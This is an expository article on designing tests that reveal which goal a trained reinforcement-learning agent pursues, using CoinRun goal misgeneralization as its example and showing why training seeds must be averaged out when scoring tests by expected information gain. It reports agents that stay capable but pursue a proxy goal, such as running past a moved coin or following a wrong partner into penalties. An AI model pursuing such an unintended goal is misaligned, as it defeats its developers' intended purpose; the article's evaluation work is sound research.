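# Training randomness as a nuisance variable in choosing tests of a learned goal

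## Telling goals apart when retraining changes behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to what it does next. The developers know the reward function because they wrote it, but it doesn't determine what the policy will pursue in situations that training never covered, because several different goals can earn exactly the same reward on every training level.

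To find out which of those goals a finished policy pursues, someone has to put it in a new situation and watch what it does. Choosing that situation is a problem of experimental design. One approach is to train extra policies, some on each suspected goal, look for a situation where they behave differently, and test the finished policy there. But training is partly random, so two policies trained on the same goal can also behave differently, and a situation may separate the extra policies for that reason alone. Statisticians have long had methods for handling this sort of unwanted variation, and the theory of how to value an experiment goes back to the 1950s. No published study appears to have combined these existing methods and run the whole procedure on a trained system, so nobody has yet shown how well it works.

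### The moved coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave an example that several later papers repeat or extend. It describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level.

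"Get the coin" and "reach the end" were therefore equivalent goals in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and wrote the two goals as separate reward functions, one for first touching the coin and one for first arriving at the right-hand end. They noted that the functions are equal on every training level, so no amount of practice on those levels could favour one goal over the other.

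Langosco and colleagues then put the coin at a random reachable spot. Their agents still moved competently through the level, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. The researchers report the same result for several agents trained separately.

An agent that runs right will sometimes bump into the coin anyway, so the pick-up rate needs a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. They think it plausible that the agent owed its small lead to having learned to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they found it jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin,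 so the percentages in the two papers are not comparable.)

In goal misgeneralization, a system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a loss of skill, using a single agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. An agent that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal can therefore do much worse than one that mostly fails to do anything.

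Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally. They compare the probability of the agent's path through a test if the agent was seeking a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with the path's probability if the agent was following a mechanical rule with no goal, averaged over many such rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the path is more probable under the goal-seeking assumption but the reward is low. They computed this for a small grid world but not for CoinRun, where the calculation would be infeasible. They found a 0.9999 probability of goal-seeking for a policy that reliably walked to where the target used to be, and about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random everywhere else.

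The evidence for the CoinRun agent's goal comes from watching its behaviour, which can be interpreted in more than one way. The agent may have been seeking the tall wall at the end of the level, rather than the coin or the end itself. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a level whose end wall the agent could pass through. An agent seeking the wall should stop at it or come back to it. Theirs reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. The test was useful because seeking the wall and seeking the end of the level would lead to different behaviour here, unlike on an ordinary level with a solid wall.

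### Candidate goals, surrogates and seeds

The permeable wall was a clever idea that somebody happened to have, but a tester would rather have a procedure for choosing tests. Suppose the tester has one trained system, the tested system, and has narrowed its possible goals down to two candidate goals, each written as a reward function: "get the coin" and "reach the end". Possible tests include putting the coin on a ledge, putting it behind the start, or removing it. Each new test takes somebody's time to build and interpret, so the tester can run only a few and must decide which.

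*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" from which testers can draw candidate goals. The set contains every reward function under which the agent's actions were the best available in all the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level. It will usually include many others, and testing will not identify the true goal if the tester leaves it out of the candidates. A candidate goal is also only a claim about behaviour. Shah and colleagues stress that, under their own definition, behaviour can be consistent with a goal even if the network does not represent that goal internally.

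To choose a test, the tester needs to know what each candidate goal predicts on it. For the coin and the end wall, the tester can mostly work this out by thinking. With a more complicated goal, or a policy with odd habits, thinking is unreliable, and the alternative is to train a surrogate policy on each candidate goal to predict how a system with that goal would behave. The training levels must be ones where the candidate rewards differ, or the surrogates for both goals would get identical training. Langosco and colleagues earlier mentioned that one could define the probability of a behaviour, given a reward, by training an algorithm on that reward and recording how it plays, though they added in a footnote that this is intractable to compute in practice. A handful of surrogates gives a rough estimate of that probability.

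The number of surrogates for each goal may have to be small. Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so training ten surrogates for each of two goals would take about 600 hours.

A training run is one complete training that produces one policy. A seed is strictly the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, but here it means everything random in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the order or choice of the training levels. An episode is one play-through of a test by one policy. Testing one surrogate for a thousand episodes shows in great detail how that policy behaves, but shows nothing about what another seed would have produced.

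### What a test is worth, in bits

The usual way to score a test before running it comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) applied Claude Shannon's mathematics of information to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. The measure, now called expected information gain, is still the most common objective in the field, according to Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues (2026) in *TestBED*, a software toolkit for designing experiments. It is well suited to finding out which goal a system pursues. A tester deciding whether to release the system might prefer a score based on how bad a wrong release would be, which the same framework allows.

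It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Write G for the unknown goal and p(g) for the probability the tester gives to candidate g. The entropy of G, in bits, is

$$H(G) = -\sum_g p(g)\,\log_2 p(g).$$

With two equally likely goals this comes to 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the tester is already 90% sure of one of them it is about 0.47 bits, and with certainty it is zero. A test produces some outcome y, Bayes' rule turns the old probabilities into new ones, and the entropy changes. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the information gain as the drop in entropy from before the outcome to after it. Since nobody knows the outcome in advance, one averages the drop over all the outcomes that might occur, each weighted by its probability. That average is the expected information gain, or EIG:

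$$\text{EIG} = H(G) - \sum_y p(y)\,H(G \mid y).$$

If the two CoinRun goals are equally likely, the tester starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. In a test that separates them perfectly, the coin lies halfway along an easy level, an agent pursuing the coin stops there, and an agent pursuing the end of the level runs past. Either outcome makes one goal certain and reduces the entropy to zero, so the EIG is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the highest possible score. On an original training level, with the coin at the far right, an agent with either goal runs to the same spot, so the probabilities don't change and the EIG is zero.

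Most tests fall in between, and how informative they are depends a lot on what the tester records. Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent to go for the coin by letting it practise on levels where the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 71.70% of such levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. Suppose, as an illustration, that these are the rates expected under the two goals, and that the tester records only whether the agent got the coin on a single level. The formula then gives about 0.013 bits. The same level might give far more information if the tester recorded whether the agent turned back for a coin it had passed.

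All these calculations assume the predictions are correct. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the approach is only as good as the match between the model (here, the surrogates) and the process that generates the data.

### The goal or the seed

In an invented example, a level has an upper and a lower path that meet again before the coin, so neither goal gives a reason to prefer one path. The tester has trained one surrogate on each candidate goal. The "get the coin" surrogate takes the upper path and the "reach the end" surrogate takes the lower, and each takes the same path every time the level is replayed. On this evidence, the two goals predict different behaviour with certainty, so the formula returns a full bit.

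The tester runs the tested system, sees it take the lower path, and concludes that its goal is to reach the end of the level. But the path depended on the training seed, and a second surrogate trained on "get the coin" might well have taken the lower path too. The test therefore gave no evidence about the system's goal, yet the tester is now certain what that goal is.

With only one surrogate per candidate goal, we can't tell from the data whether the goal or the training seed caused a difference in behaviour. If two surrogates trained on different goals take different paths, either explanation fits equally well. Separating them requires several surrogates per goal, so that we can measure the within-goal spread, which is how much behaviour differs among surrogates trained on the same goal.

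Even a careful tester can't expect to avoid this. Suppose the menu includes twenty worthless tests of this kind, and on each one the seed is equally likely to send a policy high or low. Two surrogates will differ on about ten of them, and all ten will get the highest possible score. A procedure that chooses the highest-scoring test will choose one of these as readily as a test that really separates the goals.

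The effect of the seed varies with the task, but there is good evidence that it can be large away from the training levels, which is where a tester has to look. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares models that differ only in their initial weights or in the order of their training data. Neither factor affected accuracy on data like the training data. On data of a different kind, accuracy shifted by at least 10% in a plurality of the models, and the largest shift was above 90%. The seed can even change which goal an agent appears to have. In the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), changing only the seed and retraining could switch which of two objects an agent preferred.

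Statisticians call something like the seed a nuisance variable, meaning an unknown that affects the data but is not what the experimenter wants to learn. *Randomized block designs*, in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a problem close to the tester's. Engineers at a semiconductor plant want to know whether four dosages of an implanted material lead to different electrical resistance in silicon wafers. Every wafer has to go through a furnace, and conditions vary from one furnace run to the next. If each dosage had a single run to itself, a difference in resistance could come from the dosage or from the furnace. Putting all twelve test wafers into one run would avoid this, but the furnace is also needed for production and takes only a few test wafers at a time. So the engineers put one wafer of each dosage into each of three runs and compare the dosages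 within each run.

Training runs vary by chance, as furnace runs do in an engineering experiment. Engineers can deal with this by comparing treatments within one furnace run, but a training run produces only one policy. The tester can partly make up for this by training a surrogate for each goal from the same initial weights. However, the tested system had its own training run, and even if its developers recorded the seed, the same initial weights may develop different habits when trained on another reward or on other levels. The tester therefore has to treat the seed as unknown and average the predictions for each goal over seeds before computing the score.

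The averaging also changes what the formula's terms mean. Foster (2021), in *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design*, points this out for any experiment in which the quantity of interest is only part of a larger set of unknowns. If the quantity of interest is the only unknown, any uncertainty about the outcome that remains once it is known is due to chance, and no further knowledge would remove it. With other unknowns, the remaining uncertainty also includes ignorance of those. For example, a tester who knew that the system was after the coin could still be unsure which path it would take. Some of that doubt might come from chance within the episode, and the rest would come from not knowing how the training run had shaped the system.

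## Training surrogate policies for each candidate goal

To average over seeds, a tester needs surrogate policies trained with several seeds for each candidate goal, and a record of what each policy does on every candidate test. The following procedure combines practices from separate studies.

1. List the candidate goals and write each as a reward function, with a rule for when an episode ends.
2. Choose training levels on which the candidate rewards differ.
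3. Train several surrogates on each candidate goal, with a new seed each time and everything else as close as possible to the tested system's training.
4. Check that each surrogate plays competently.
5. Run every surrogate on every candidate test for several episodes, and record the outcome in a form chosen in advance, such as "turned back for the coin" or "carried on to the end".

The result is a table with a row for each surrogate and a column for each test. Training takes most of the compute. Once the surrogates are trained, adding a test takes only some extra episodes, but a new candidate goal requires a new set of training runs.

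In step 1, it is easy to overlook that the level has to continue after the agent touches the coin. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the level, which did no harm while the coin was always at the far right. If the tester moves the coin, keeps this rule, and rewards a surrogate for reaching the end of the level, the surrogate loses its reward when it touches the coin by accident. It should therefore learn to dodge the coin. The tested system had no reason to dodge coins in training, so this surrogate would be a poor guide to how a system with the goal "reach the end" behaves.

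### Why the original levels are not enough

Training the surrogates on exactly the levels that the tested system trained on can't work if the candidate goals earned identical reward there. A goal affects training only through the numbers that its reward function returns as the agent plays, and on the original CoinRun levels the reward functions for "get the coin" and "reach the end" return the same number after every action.

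Imagine two training runs with the same seed, one for each reward. The first action earns the same reward in both, so the algorithm makes the same change to both networks. The next action is then the same too, and so on until training ends with two identical policies. Since this holds for every seed, the two goals lead to the same distribution of policies. Write π for a policy and L₀ for the original levels:

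$$p(\pi \mid g_1, L_0) = p(\pi \mid g_2, L_0).$$

What a policy does on a test depends on the policy and on chance within the episode. It doesn't depend on which of two equal rewards the tester had in mind while training it. So for any outcome y of any test,

$$p(y \mid g_1) = \sum_\pi p(y \mid \pi)\,p(\pi \mid g_1, L_0) = \sum_\pi p(y \mid \pi)\,p(\pi \mid g_2, L_0) = p(y \mid g_2).$$

The outcome therefore carries no information about the goal, so the EIG is zero for every test. If the tester trains five surrogates on each reward and the two groups behave differently, the difference comes entirely from the seeds.

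The argument requires the rewards to match at every step, not just to agree on the best behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for a proxy goal is also best for the true goal. On such a level the two rewards may still differ along the way. One might give a small reward for each new stretch of ground and a large one for the coin, while the other rewards only the coin. The same route could be best under both, yet training would proceed differently and might leave the surrogates with different habits. A test could then separate the two groups of surrogates by how they were rewarded, even though both pursue the same thing.

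The scale of a reward raises a similar problem. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which behaviour is best. The scale may still affect a learning algorithm, so the tester should put all the candidate rewards on a common scale before training.

The surrogates therefore have to be trained on levels where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. This makes levels with moved coins familiar to the surrogates, while they are new to the tested system. The tested system's training also happened to favour one goal among several that scored equally well, whereas a surrogate's reward penalized the alternative. A "get the coin" surrogate can therefore help predict what a coin-seeking system would do, but not how likely the original training was to produce one. The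 tester has to estimate that separately, as the starting probability p(g). A later section discusses how much harm unrepresentative surrogates would do.

### How many levels have to separate the goals

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed only in what share of their training levels had a randomly placed coin, then tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins. Agents trained with a 2% share skipped the coin much less often than the original agents did, and larger shares reduced skipping further.

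The ordinary agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested missed about 41% of moved coins. If 2% of training levels have moved coins, an agent like that loses its reward on only about 0.8% of all levels, though this estimate is rough because it combines two teams' experiments. A loss of that size was apparently enough to change what the CoinRun agents learned to pursue.

Including a few training levels that separate the true goal from a proxy isn't always enough to stop a policy from learning the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small mazes and varied the share of such levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one maze, a mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the levels had cheese somewhere else. The threshold was about the same in a maze where the mouse had to open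 chests with keys and tended to hoard the keys. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the CoinRun series as showing that 2% prevents goal misgeneralization, but Langosco and colleagues claimed only a great improvement, so I would not assume that 2% is enough for other tasks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that rare levels can fail to shape the goal a policy learns. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops once a policy's average score is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on levels where the goals agree, and at most 1 on each level where they differ. If the levels where they differ make up a share α of training, the policy's average loss is at most α. So whenever α ≤ ε, training can stop at a policy with the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this is possible,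 because it doesn't address which of the good-enough policies training tends to find.

A "get the coin" surrogate can therefore learn to ignore the coin, just as the tested system may have done. To guard against this, the tester can make levels that separate the goals a large share of the surrogates' training levels, and check each surrogate on new levels of the same kind. But a larger share also makes the surrogates' training less like the tested system's.

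The variety also has to be of the right kind. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent earns reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, and they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained with the same reward on episodes of 100 steps also experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps of the test.

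### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Shah and colleagues say that when several policies fit the training levels equally well, which one emerges depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others) and on random effects such as the initial weights. The tester should treat these two influences differently.

The inductive biases come largely from the architecture and the training algorithm, which the tested system's developers chose and can report. The tester should copy both, because surrogates with a different architecture would differ from the tested system in ways unrelated to training randomness. The amount of training should also match, because it can affect the goal. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents slightly less prone to misgeneralize.

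Small technical settings belong on the same list. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) warn that choices made for convenience, such as the rule for drawing initial weights or the learning-rate schedule, can determine how a model behaves in the real world even when they don't affect its ordinary test scores. So the tester should use the tested system's rule for drawing initial weights, but draw new weights for each run.

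Each run should also use a different sample of levels. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels from a program that could as easily have generated 100,000 others. The share of levels with moved coins should stay the same in every sample, because the tester chose it rather than leaving it to chance.

The remaining source of randomness is the order of the data. In reinforcement learning the tester can't hold this fixed, because an agent's actions determine what it sees next, and two agents that differ in one early action soon have different experiences. Language models have a milder version of the problem. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models from several seeds. They point out that a new seed changed the training sequences themselves as well as their order, because their software shuffles documents before packing them into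 sequences. Each run therefore had sequences that no other run had.

The tester doesn't need to separate these sources, because the predictions for each goal should reflect their combined effect. It makes sense to vary them all at once, since varying only one could understate the spread. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work on fine-tuning BERT, a language model, in which initial weights and data order both contributed to the differences between runs.

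### How much equally good runs can differ

One surrogate per goal may not be enough, because runs with the same good score can behave differently. The best-known evidence comes from D'Amour and colleagues, who call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. They retrained models with changes as small as a new seed, confirmed that ordinary performance stayed the same, and then gave the models "stress tests" on deliberately altered or selected inputs. The models diverged on the stress tests in every area the team studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. People often explain a model's failures after release by a mismatch between the training data and the real world, but that alone would not explain why models with the same training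 fail differently.

Training a large model many times is expensive, so researchers began to publish sets of models for others to study. In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 models with the same design as BERT and similar settings but different seeds. PolyPythias extended the idea to models that generate text, with ten runs at each of five sizes. Average accuracy was generally consistent across the seeds at each size. To see whether the runs also gave the same individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two models always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, that would mean that two runs gave the same answer about five times in eight. Runs with similar average accuracy can therefore differ on many individual questions, although some of the disagreement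 may come from questions on which these small models were close to guessing.

Larger models may vary less across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions became less similar partway through training, and only the larger models' predictions later became more similar again. Predictions converged sooner and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones.

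Two studies from 2026 suggest that the spread across seeds depends heavily on what one measures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for the same model with three seeds. But across those seeds, the effect of an added training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit.

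*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a larger contrast, in models that learned to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, the models always reasoned in Greek and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words, but the rate at which they failed to answer in the required form ranged from 3% to 41%. Accuracy was also unstable, and the repeat runs overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

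None of these language-model studies tested surrogates for candidate goals, so their numbers don't apply to CoinRun. But the studies give the tester a reason to measure the within-goal spread separately for each test and each recorded outcome. Surrogates for the same goal may finish nearly the same number of levels but differ completely in whether they turn back for a coin.

### Dropping unskilled runs

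Some training runs go wrong. Among the 50 runs in PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers, both at the largest model size, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. Both had sudden jumps in training error. A surrogate from such a run may get stuck on a test for reasons unrelated to its goal.

One reason to leave out a weak surrogate is that the tester already knows the tested system is skilled, and the predictions should use that knowledge. If the tested system finishes 95% of ordinary levels, a surrogate that finishes 60% is not a plausible model of it. Dropping weak surrogates changes the prediction from what a system trained on this goal would do to what a skilled one would do, which is closer to what the tester wants.

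But dropping runs can also remove real variation. Suppose some seeds produce bold "get the coin" surrogates that jump for coins on high ledges and sometimes die, while others produce cautious ones that leave those coins alone. A strict limit on deaths would remove the bold surrogates. The tester would then predict with near certainty that a coin-seeking system would ignore a coin on a high ledge, and would be wrong if the tested system were bold.

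It's safer to measure a surrogate's skill on ordinary levels than on the candidate tests. Langosco and colleagues did this in the CoinRun series, counting a failure of capability when an agent died or got stuck on levels with the coin in its usual place. Judging skill on the candidate tests themselves would be the worst mistake. If a tester drops every "get the coin" surrogate that misses the coin on a test, the rest will agree perfectly because the selection removed all the disagreement. The tester should set the skill threshold before looking at any test, apply it to the tested system too, and report how many runs it removed for each goal. If one goal is harder to learn than the other, its surviving surrogates will have been more heavily selected.

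A surrogate can also do well on ordinary levels but fail an unusual test. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a model as capable of a task if a little extra training quickly makes it good at that task, compared with learning from scratch. The tester could therefore train a copy of the failing surrogate briefly on the test, and rapid improvement would suggest that the surrogate already had the skill. It is harder to decide what to do with a surrogate that plays well but pursues a goal other than its own reward, as happened when retraining with a new seed switched an agent's preferred object in a maze. Dropping that surrogate would ignore the possibility that training on a reward produces a different goal, which is part of the problem.

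### Training costs and a cheaper substitute

Each CoinRun agent trained for 200 million steps. At the 30 hours per run mentioned earlier, training ten surrogates for each of five candidate goals would take one processor about two months. For language models, the computation required soon becomes prohibitive. Because of limited computing power, Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and the synthetic pre-pretraining study used single runs for its main experiments. The number of runs a tester needs depends on how the score is estimated.

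Starting from a policy that already plays well reduces the training needed. Armstrong and colleagues made their coin-seeking agent by training an ordinary agent for 100,000 more steps, one two-thousandth of its original training. The resulting agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins that had been moved. Surrogates made this way from a single starting policy would also share its training history, so they would probably vary much less than surrogates trained from separate seeds.

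Skipping training and calculating the behaviour from the reward takes even less work. This is the usual approach in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In the active version, the experimenter also chooses the situations in which to watch the agent. Amin and Singh showed that several quite different rewards may explain the same behaviour in a single environment, but that a well-chosen series of environments can identify the true reward, except for properties such as its scale. Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment.

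*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a similar assumption to help engineers find flaws in a self-driving car's reward function. The method scores possible traffic situations by how much information each should give about the intended reward. It predicts the car's behaviour by computing the best trajectory for each candidate reward, so the prediction does not depend on a random seed.

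Real agents make mistakes, so many researchers use a softer assumption. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a human expert with a Boltzmann-rational policy, which chooses better actions more often but not always. The probability of action a in state s is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

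Here Q*(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always acting optimally.

Bajgar and colleagues choose where on a grid of squares the expert should start its next demonstration. They draw 20 reward functions that fit the evidence so far, simulate two paths for each, and multiply the probabilities of the actions in a path to get the path's probability. They use these probabilities to estimate the expected information gain (EIG) of each starting square. Each choice took about 6 seconds, plus about 20 seconds to draw the reward functions. The method learned the reward faster than choosing squares at random. An older method chose squares where the expert's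 actions were hard to predict, and it kept choosing a "jail" square that the expert could not leave. Every action there was equally good, so the expert's behaviour was unpredictable but revealed nothing about the reward.

This substitute also avoids the problem of identical rewards. The calculation applies the reward directly to the test level, so it doesn't matter that two goals agreed on every training level. Q* can be hard to compute, however. A computer can find it exactly on a grid of 36 squares, but in a game like CoinRun, where the agent sees only pixels, the tester would probably have to train a network to approximate it, and much of the saving would disappear.

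The larger problem is that a Boltzmann-rational policy draws fresh noise at every action, while a training seed affects everything the trained policy does. Suppose a level has ten forks, each with an upper and a lower path, and the tested system goes up every time. A coin-seeking agent has a 55% chance of going up at each fork, and an end-seeking agent has a 45% chance. If each choice is independent, as in the Boltzmann model, this result is (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, times as probable for a coin-seeker. If the percentages instead describe training runs, so that 55% of coin-seeking surrogates and 45% of end-seeking ones always go up, the ratio is only 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, because the last nine forks add no evidence to the first. The Boltzmann model would then make the tester far too confident by counting one habit as ten separate pieces of evidence.

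## Scoring a test by what it says about the goal

Once several surrogates for each candidate goal have played the candidate tests, the tester can calculate how much each test should reveal about the goal. The first step is to work out what each goal predicts. As before, G is the tested system's unknown goal. Write S for its unknown seed, Y for what it does in one episode of a test, and p(y | g, s) for the probability that a policy trained on goal g with seed s ends its episode in outcome y. The prediction for the goal alone is the average of these probabilities over seeds, each weighted by how likely that seed is:

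$$p(y \mid g) = \sum_s p(s \mid g)\,p(y \mid g, s).$$

Usually p(s | g) is the same for every goal, because a random-number generator draws the seed independently of the reward. The distribution can differ if the tester has dropped unskilled runs, since a seed that works well with one reward may fail with another.

The sum covers far more seeds than anyone can train, so the tester has to estimate it from a few surrogates. The score is easier to understand if we first suppose that the tester knows these probabilities exactly.

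### The marginal score

The earlier formula for expected information gain (EIG) measured the average drop in the entropy of the goal. Surrogates supply predictions in the other direction, from goals to outcomes, so it helps to rewrite the formula:

$$I(G;Y) = \sum_{g,y} p(g,y)\log_2\frac{p(g \mid y)}{p(g)} = \sum_{g,y} p(g,y)\log_2\frac{p(y \mid g)}{p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G).$$

The first expression is the drop in entropy, written as a single average over goals and outcomes. The second follows from Bayes' rule, which makes the two ratios equal. In the last, H(Y) is the entropy of the overall prediction p(y) = Σ p(g) p(y | g), and H(Y | G) is the entropy of the prediction p(y | g) for each goal, averaged over the goals.

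H(Y) is the tester's uncertainty about what the system will do, and H(Y | G) is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the tester knew the goal. The difference is the marginal EIG, so called because the tester has already averaged over (marginalized) the seeds. It is zero only if the outcome probabilities are the same under every goal.

Statisticians already use this formula to choose experiments that distinguish between rival scientific models. *Active Discrimination Learning for Gaussian Process Models* (2022) describes it as the most common Bayesian criterion for that purpose. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) covers the closest match to the tester's problem, in which each rival model has its own unknown parameters and the experimenter averages over them to get the model's prediction. Replacing the models with candidate goals and the parameters with seeds, a substitution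 that appears to be new, gives the marginal EIG.

A program trained by averaging over a nuisance variable can still learn to respond to it. In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) trained a program to choose drug infusion rates that reveal how fast a simulated patient absorbs a drug. They treated how fast the patient clears the drug as a nuisance variable and averaged over it. The program still learned to resume the infusion earlier in patients who cleared the drug quickly, because the most informative schedule for measuring absorption depended on clearance.

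### Information about the goal and about the seed

It is easy to do the averaging in the wrong order. Suppose the tester calculates the entropy of each surrogate's behaviour separately and then averages the entropies. The result is H(Y | G, S), and subtracting it from H(Y) gives a different score, the joint EIG:

$$I(G,S;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G,S).$$

The joint EIG is the expected information gain about the goal and the seed together. Since a goal and a seed determine a policy, it measures how well a test distinguishes individual policies, whatever goals they were trained on. A tester who pools all the surrogates and looks for the test on which they disagree most is in effect using this score.

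The two scores are related by the chain rule for information. For any goal, seed and outcome,

$$\frac{p(y \mid g,s)}{p(y)} = \frac{p(y \mid g)}{p(y)} \times \frac{p(y \mid g,s)}{p(y \mid g)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging each term over all combinations of goal, seed and outcome then gives

$$I(G,S;Y) = I(G;Y) + I(S;Y \mid G).$$

The first term on the right is the marginal EIG. The second is the information the outcome gives about the seed when the goal is already known. It equals H(Y | G) − H(Y | G, S) and measures the within-goal spread in bits. If all surrogates trained on the same goal have the same outcome probabilities, this term is zero and the two scores are equal. Neither term can be negative, so the joint EIG is never smaller than the marginal EIG.

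A test can therefore get a high joint EIG by separating goals or by separating seeds, and the total doesn't show which. *Laplace-Based Strategies for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design with Nuisance Uncertainty* (Bartuska, Espath and Tempone, 2023) averages over nuisance parameters before choosing a design, because the aim is to reduce uncertainty only about the parameters of interest.

### Four tests

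An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. The candidate goals are "get the coin" and "reach the end", each with probability one half. The tester will choose one of four tests, run it for one episode, and record only whether the system takes the coin.

- **Test 1.** Every surrogate takes the coin in every episode.
- **Test 2.** Every coin-goal surrogate takes the coin in 90% of episodes, and every end-goal surrogate takes it in 20%.
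- **Test 3.** Half the training runs for each goal produce a policy that always takes the coin, and the other half produce one that never does.
- **Test 4.** Each policy again either always or never takes the coin, but 60% of coin-goal runs take it, compared with 40% of end-goal runs.

| | Marginal EIG (bits) | Seed term (bits) | Joint EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test 2 | 0.397 | 0 | 0.397 |
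| Test 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test 4 | 0.029 | 0.971 | 1 |

In Test 2, the overall chance that the system takes the coin is 55%, the average of 90% under the coin goal and 20% under the end goal, so H(Y) is 0.9928 bits. The entropy is 0.4690 bits under the coin goal and 0.7219 bits under the end goal, which average 0.5955 bits. Subtracting this average from H(Y) gives a marginal EIG of 0.3973 bits. The seed term is zero because runs with the same goal behave alike, and the remaining uncertainty comes from chance within the episode.

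In Test 3, the system takes the coin half the time whatever its goal, so H(Y) and H(Y | G) are both 1 bit and the marginal EIG is zero. But once the goal and seed are known, the outcome is certain, so H(Y | G, S) is zero and the joint EIG is 1 bit. That bit is information only about which kind of training run the system came from. Test 4 is nearly as bad, because learning the goal would reduce the uncertainty about the outcome only from 1 bit to 0.971.

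A tester who ranks tests by the joint EIG will choose Test 3 or Test 4, and one who ranks them by the marginal EIG will choose Test 2. Suppose each names the more probable goal after seeing the outcome. They will be right 85% of the time with Test 2, 60% with Test 4, and 50% with Test 3, which is no better than guessing.

These scores are averages, and a single outcome can leave the tester less certain than before. Suppose the tester was already 90% sure that the system's goal was to reach the end of the level, ran Test 2, and saw it take the coin. The probability of the end goal would fall to two thirds, and the entropy would rise from 0.47 to 0.92 bits. The test would still have been worth running, because its marginal EIG from that starting point is about 0.145 bits.

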